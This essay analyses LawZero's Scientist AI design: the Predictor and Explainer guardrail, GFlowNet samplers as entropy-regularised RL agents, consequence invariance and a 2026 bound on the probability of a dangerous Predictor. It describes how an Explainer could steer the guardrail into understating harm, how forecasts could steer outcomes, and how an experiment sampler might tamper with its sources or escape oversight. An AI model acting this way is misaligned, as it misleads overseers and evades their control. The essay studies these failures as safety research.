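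The divergence penalty for understating a harm's probability by a factor of 2.5 shrinks as the harm becomes rarer. At 0.1%, it is smaller than the penalty for a harmless disagreement between 70% and 72%. The gap in log-odds, which the guardrail uses, stays almost the same. A squared log ratio would penalize all three understatements equally. Bengio and colleagues don't say which kind of penalty J should use, and the strength of their argument depends on that choice.

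A long argument can reduce the penalty for the understatement even further, because ten small clashes in the same direction are together penalized only about a tenth as much as one large clash with the same total effect.

The penalty also depends on which queries the training includes. J is a weighted average of the losses on individual queries, and Bengio and colleagues require queries about harm to have a minimum share of the weight, though they don't specify how large. The minimum applies to these queries as a group, so the question about the script and the backup could have almost no weight of its own. Every possible combination of statements gives another version of this question, so the number of versions grows very quickly as statements are added. Most of them will never appear in training, and the Predictor will have to generalise to them from others.

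Samiei and colleagues warn that examining only part of a model can miss inconsistencies elsewhere, and that repairing one inconsistency can create others outside that part. The Explainer offers some protection because it also proposes the statements during training, so the Predictor will get many chances to correct its estimates for statements the Explainer proposes often. The main danger comes from statements that are rare in training but common in use, such as those an outside agent puts into its requests.

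Bengio and colleagues' other safeguard is that people can read the statements behind an answer and might spot an argument that serves a hidden goal. In the script example, though, the explanation would show a possible backup and two modest risks, which would give a reader no reason for suspicion unless the system also showed the direct estimate of 10%.

### Training the judge against the chooser

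Fornasiere and colleagues compare the design to proof systems in which a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. One of their examples is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which analyses a debate between two AIs with nearly the same division of labour as the redesign. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and must say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

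They prove that the estimator can find probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than the prover. On average, the prover then can't pick out a subclaim on which the estimator is significantly wrong. The script example lacks this protection, which depends on constructing the estimator in response to a particular prover. The 2026 redesign has no such step, so an Explainer that changed after the Predictor's training could find weaknesses that the earlier one had never exposed.

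The protocol also rejects arguments whose conclusions depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that this will exclude some correct arguments, because the protocol can't distinguish them from false ones that are equally fragile. A guardrail could apply a similar test. If the two estimates for the script rose by half, from 2% and 6% to 3% and 9%, their average would be 6% and the guardrail would block the script, so the argument for allowing it is too fragile and shouldn't overrule a direct estimate of 10%.

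LawZero could also add a search for damaging statements to the Predictor's training. One step would look for a statement that changes the Predictor's answer, and the next would correct the Predictor so that the statement no longer changes it. Samiei and colleagues show that their framework covers this kind of adversarial training for classifiers, which alternates between finding an input that fools the classifier and correcting the classifier. The search would reward contradictions among the Predictor's own answers, so it wouldn't need information about the answers' effects in the world.

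### What remains untested

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the Explainer can reveal only beliefs the system can put into words. Other beliefs might stay in the network's internal representations, where a hidden process could produce mostly coherent explanations while skewing the answers that matter for safety. They don't claim to rule this out, but rely on a separate argument that training is very unlikely to produce such a network.

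Their claims about accuracy apply as data and computation grow without limit. After any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be confidently wrong on some queries, though they expect such queries to become rare in use. That is less reassuring if an Explainer or a user seeks them out. How much error remains after a given amount of computation is also a question for future work.

The paper reports no experiments on the design. In its press release, LawZero (2026) called the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Fornasiere and colleagues write that they are evaluating each component at increasing scales. The redesign calls for training the Predictor from scratch, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model with the new objective could provide early evidence.

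They also propose checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers when someone paraphrases or translates a statement, and whether it distinguishes a fact from a report of that fact. Keeping the question fixed while varying the statements that the Explainer raises would measure this kind of steering directly, but none of the tests they list does this.

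## Does choosing early pieces for where they lead make the sampler an agent?

A GFlowNet fits the mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning agent, but the outcomes that guide its choices are finished explanations. Whether it is an agent in the dangerous sense depends on what its reward measures and whether that reward ever starts to reflect events in the world.

The terms used to describe a GFlowNet make it sound like an agent. It is a *policy*, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing an action in each state. In their tutorial, Bengio and colleagues call its steps internal actions and liken them to the small choices a thinking agent makes about its own computation. The sampler also chooses each early piece by the total reward of everything that piece can lead to. Planners choose first moves for their later results too, which is a worry because Scientist AI is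 supposed to explain the world without planning to change it.

### The proof of equivalence

Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, prove that the resemblance is exact. In *entropy-regularised* reinforcement learning, the agent receives rewards plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. *Entropy* measures this variety, and is zero when a choice is certain and highest when all options are equally likely. Such an agent becomes a GFlowNet if its reward for finishing an explanation is the logarithm of the GFlowNet's reward for that explanation, and the bonus has a weight of 1.

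The table works this out for the power cut, where the four explanations have rewards of 1, 1, 5 (the storm) and 1.

| How the sampler draws explanations | Average log reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the storm | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| All four equally often | 0.40 | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| In proportion to reward | 1.01 | 1.07 | 2.08 |

The highest possible total is 2.08, the logarithm of the total reward Z = 8. Only the GFlowNet's distribution reaches it, and every other sampler falls short by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution.

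The equivalence also covers the first choice. In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a state is the total the agent can expect to collect from there on. Tiapkin and colleagues show that the best achievable value of a state is the logarithm of its flow, so the flow that guides the first choice acts as a value function. Placing the fault in the street has a value of log 6 and the start has a value of log 8, so the agent chooses the street with probability e^(log 6 − log 8) = 6/8.

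Emmanuel Bengio's team had already proved the equivalence for objects with a single route. With several routes, an uncorrected agent counts an explanation's reward once per route, and researchers long took this to mean that the equivalence failed. Tiapkin and colleagues restore the equivalence by adding log P_B to the agent's reward at every step, where P_B is the backward policy. In the storm, tree and cable example, the step that completes {storm, tree} then adds log ½. Each of that explanation's two routes totals log 2 + log ½ = 0, and the cable's only route totals log 2. Exponentiating these totals gives the three routes weights of 1, 1 and 2, so each explanation appears in half the draws.

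Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, show that only the sum of these corrections along a route matters, so a designer can spread the rewards over the steps in any way. They also prove that trajectory balance is equivalent to an older reinforcement-learning method, Path Consistency Learning, when the rewards include the correction.

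Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the first GFlowNet experiments, where reinforcement learning did poorly, compared the methods without the correction and with the wrong weight on entropy. They fixed both and tested Munchausen DQN, a standard algorithm, on the same kind of grid. When every method used the same fixed backward policy, Munchausen DQN approached the correct distribution faster than three GFlowNet losses. When the GFlowNets could learn their backward policies, sub-trajectory balance sometimes did better.

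### What "no reward signal" can mean

In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues ask whether a Scientist AI might behave like a reinforcement-learning agent trained in a simulation, and answer in part that it has no explicit reward signal. Taken literally, this is false for a Scientist AI built on GFlowNets, because the same paper defines a GFlowNet as a policy trained to sample objects in proportion to a reward function. Training on that explicit reward is a form of reinforcement learning.

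The statement is defensible in a narrower sense, because training never rewards the system for an outcome in the world. It adjusts the network's parameters to fit a static dataset and a fixed prior, and the only "environment" is the computation itself. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance elsewhere in the paper, where they compare Bayesian training to reward matching with entropy regularisation and contrast both with reward maximisation.

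*Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) notes that the equivalence results concern the entropy-regularised objective, which differs from the goal of standard reinforcement learning. In the table, a sampler that always draws the storm has the highest average log reward, 1.61, but the lowest total. A GFlowNet, which is trained to match the reward distribution, therefore does worse if it concentrates on its best option as a standard reward-maximising agent would.

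But only one setting, the weight on entropy, separates the sampler from a maximiser. If each explanation has one route, halving that weight squares the rewards, and the sampler becomes a maximiser as the weight approaches zero. Variety doesn't make a policy harmless, either. If the reward measured how well a plan would bring down the power grid, a perfect GFlowNet would produce many different, effective plans for doing so. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximisation.

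So most of the reassurance has to come from what the reward measures. Prior times likelihood depends only on the data and the explanation's content, so what the neighbours do after reading an explanation doesn't affect how much flow passes through its early pieces. The sampler's early choices take into account only what could lead to a high-reward finished explanation, because nothing that happens afterwards changes the reward.

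### Affordances, goals and intelligence

Bengio and colleagues describe agency as requiring three things: *affordances*, the actions open to a system; *goal-directedness*, a drive towards some outcomes over others; and *intelligence*, which covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. They argue that removing any one would be enough to prevent agency, but they restrict both affordances and goal-directedness as an extra precaution.

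Their argument about affordances fits the inference machine, which only returns a number, better than it fits the sampler. In the earlier example, the sampler has a thousand options at every step and 10³⁰ possible chains. As long as its explanations only feed into an average, this freedom stays inside the computer. Once people read the explanations, the sampler is choosing text that may persuade them. Showing people the latent statements behind an answer, as the 2026 redesign can, makes the system easier to audit but also gives it more ways to influence its readers.

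Whether the sampler counts as an agent depends on whether it is goal-directed. For Bengio and colleagues, a system has a goal if it breaks a symmetry by favouring one outcome in its environment over another, all else being equal. A chess program favours winning over losing. A classifier trained on log-likelihood has no such preference, but it acquires one if a designer gives one class twice the weight. By this test, a sampler that draws from the posterior looks like the ordinary classifier, since it favours one explanation over another only as far as the prior and the evidence support it. A sampler trained on squared rewards looks more like the altered classifier because it counts the same evidence twice, although it still favours an explanation rather than a state of the world.

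They add that a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of it, which a Scientist AI lacks between queries. This part of the argument is weaker, because a chess network can pick each move from the current board alone and still play to win. Its preference for winning is in its trained weights. Resetting a GFlowNet after each query would erase its record of progress on a plan but would not remove a preference in its weights.

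A good sampler needs intelligence to recognise which early pieces lead to good explanations, and a better one will look further ahead.

### Training that ignores consequences

In the 2026 redesign, Bengio and colleagues replace the general claim about reward with *consequence invariance*, a specific rule for training the Predictor. The training objective, the parameter updates and the choice of which version to keep must not favour a Predictor because of the actual or predicted consequences of its released answers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, as long as training judges only how well those forecasts match the posterior.

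LawZero gives the example of a Brazil footballer asked to predict the result of a match he is playing in. The player can guarantee a correct prediction by forecasting a defeat and then throwing the game. Training could unintentionally teach a Predictor something similar. If developers released several versions and kept the one whose forecasts most often came true, they would favour versions whose forecasts helped cause the outcomes they predicted. Under the rule, developers must choose between versions using only the fixed dataset.

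Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally, using symmetry. If nothing in the past determines a future coin toss, swapping heads and tails leaves the prior unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if every such swap, applied consistently to all the questions and answers, also leaves the loss and the probabilities of the updates unchanged. The posterior meets this condition, but an objective that rewarded Predictors for bringing about heads would not, because after the swap it would reward them for tails.

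One of their examples shows how a Predictor could steer without ever being wrong. A marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to publish. A Predictor could push the marker towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

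Testing the Predictor with left and right swapped exposes this strategy. A Predictor that passes the test and forecasts 75% for a move to the right at −5 must forecast 75% for a move to the left at +5. The steering strategy forecasts a move to the right at both positions, so it fails. But a Predictor that pushed the marker towards 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and add that how strong the protection is depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

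They require only the training process to be invariant, because an imperfect Predictor will make lopsided errors however it is trained. They also acknowledge that the formal condition is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and that more work is needed to establish exactly how it relates to the plain-language rule.

### The 2026 safety bound

A training process that never rewards steering could still produce a steering Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the chance of this. They first fix a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set threshold, compared with never answering. They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands of equal training loss. At every stage of training,

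P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

- **R** is the dangerous fraction among randomly initialised Predictors, taken in whichever loss band has the highest fraction.
- **C** is the enrichment factor, the most by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within any band.

If R were one in a billion and training increased the dangerous fraction a thousandfold (C = 1,000), the chance would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, so it would guarantee nothing.

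The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is by definition at most C × R, and averaging over the bands preserves that limit. The substantive claims are therefore that R is tiny and that C is not enormous. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute either number directly.

They argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. Its guardrail would have to miss the danger 10,000 times. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

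They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The caveat matters because mistakes by one network often share a cause. A Predictor that underrates slow, cumulative harm would miss most of the 10,000 moments at once, and if 1% of Predictors had that flaw, R would be nearer to 10^−2. An Explainer could also cause correlated mistakes. If it raised the same reassuring statement for every request, as in the case of the backup, one incoherence in the Predictor could mislead the guardrail in thousands of conversations.

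This weakness also appears, in more abstract terms, in the paper's appendix. According to the argument there, the dangerous fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of independent ways in which Predictors at the same loss can differ, but this advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises. Rare harms may be such a case, because the penalty for understating a risk can shrink as the risk does.

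Consequence invariance supports the claim about C. If no signal points towards dangerous Predictors, training could concentrate on them only if they happened to correlate with something it does respond to, such as the shape of the loss. The claim is plausible but still an assumption. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing it by checking whether gradients and other quantities visible to training can predict which Predictors belong to a stand-in dangerous group. They also propose searching for dangerous Predictors within a narrow loss band. This search could refute a small R by finding many of them, but it could not establish that R is small. Ordinary sampling reveals little about the bands where training ends, because random networks almost never reach a low loss.

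The safety case also requires that the exact posterior, used behind the same guardrail, stay below the harm threshold. The theorem doesn't rule out a large cumulative effect from many releases that each look acceptable. It also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so it leaves out hazards that the data don't reveal.

### Does the bound cover the Explainer?

Choosing early pieces for where they lead makes the sampler only partly an agent. Bengio and colleagues present the bound as a result about one component, the Predictor. But their notation for the Predictor also covers answers averaged over the Explainer's statements. If the bound applies to this combined Predictor, it also limits the chance that the Explainer makes it dangerous by leading the system to understate harm.

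This works only if the assumption about C also holds for the Explainer's training, which the redesign leaves open. If LawZero used a balance loss with prior times likelihood as the reward, it could argue that this training is as blind to consequences as the Predictor's. That argument would fail if LawZero rewarded explanations that users found convincing. The flow through an opening would then partly reflect how persuasive it was, and the Explainer would learn to choose openings that persuade users.

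The bound also leaves out the text of the explanations. It models the system's output as a probability or a refusal to answer, so it doesn't limit the harm that a correct probability could do when it comes with a misleading explanation.

### How the sampler could acquire a goal

Rewarding persuasion would obviously break the rule. The 2025 plan already includes a subtler case, a proposal for a separate GFlowNet to design experiments. The more information an experiment should provide about competing theories, the more likely this GFlowNet would be to sample it. To estimate that information, the system would draw an experiment, a relevant theory and the outcome the theory predicts, all in simulation.

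Of all the samplers in the plan, this one comes closest to an agent. Its outputs are actions, though people carry them out, and its reward depends on what those actions are expected to reveal. It might propose cutting the power to a whole district because that could be a very informative way to locate a fault. Bengio and colleagues anticipate that it might also propose tampering with its information sources. As one would with an agent, they would exclude tampering from the permitted experiments and have a guardrail check each proposal.

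Drift could also come from the training data. In the 2025 plan, the inference machine learns from the world model's theories and may also help to score them. Bengio and colleagues expect poor approximations to understate a theory's likelihood. If the sampler seldom draws a theory, the inference machine gets few examples of it and may therefore underrate it, lowering its reward further. This loop would produce drift without agency, since nothing in it interacts with the outside world.

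The redesign keeps the effects of released answers out of the current training run, but it leaves a longer feedback loop because developers can record those effects in the dataset for a later run. Suppose a Scientist AI publishes the storm explanation and a hundred newspapers repeat it. The next version should treat each article as a claim with a source. If the records show that all hundred copied the AI, the articles add almost no evidence about the storm. If the sources are missing, they look like a hundred separate reports. An explanation would then gain support in the next version just because people like to repeat it, so the dataset would select for influence even though no one rewarded it. Bengio and colleagues require the data to be neutral and consider harmful selection very unlikely to happen by accident. Their analysis does not cover deliberate attempts to engineer the data.

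### Objections about answers and experiments

Some objections to Scientist AI concern its answers more than its sampler. An AI that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues note that a system trained to maximise its long-term accuracy might benefit from making the world more predictable. They reply with consequence invariance, which deals with this objection as far as training goes.

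Critics also argue that a system with no goals could recommend creating one that has them. Someone who asks how to cure cancer might receive a plan that includes building a powerful agent, simply because that plan could be an accurate answer. The guardrail is meant to prevent this. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. The guardrail would stop an agent-building plan only if it detected the danger, and the 2026 safety case doesn't cover people who deliberately misuse an honest Predictor.

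A third criticism is that science requires action. Observations alone often can't distinguish cause from correlation, so a system that never intervenes may learn less than one that does, and laboratories that let their AIs experiment would gain an advantage. Bengio and colleagues answer that people can run the experiments and add the results to the dataset. Where a system needs to search or use tools, they would put the agency in separate code that people can audit, and any learned component that chooses tools would have to be judged by whether it lowers the training loss, never by its effect on the world. This answers the objection in principle, but waiting for people to run experiments takes time, so competition would push developers to let the experiment sampler run its own proposals.
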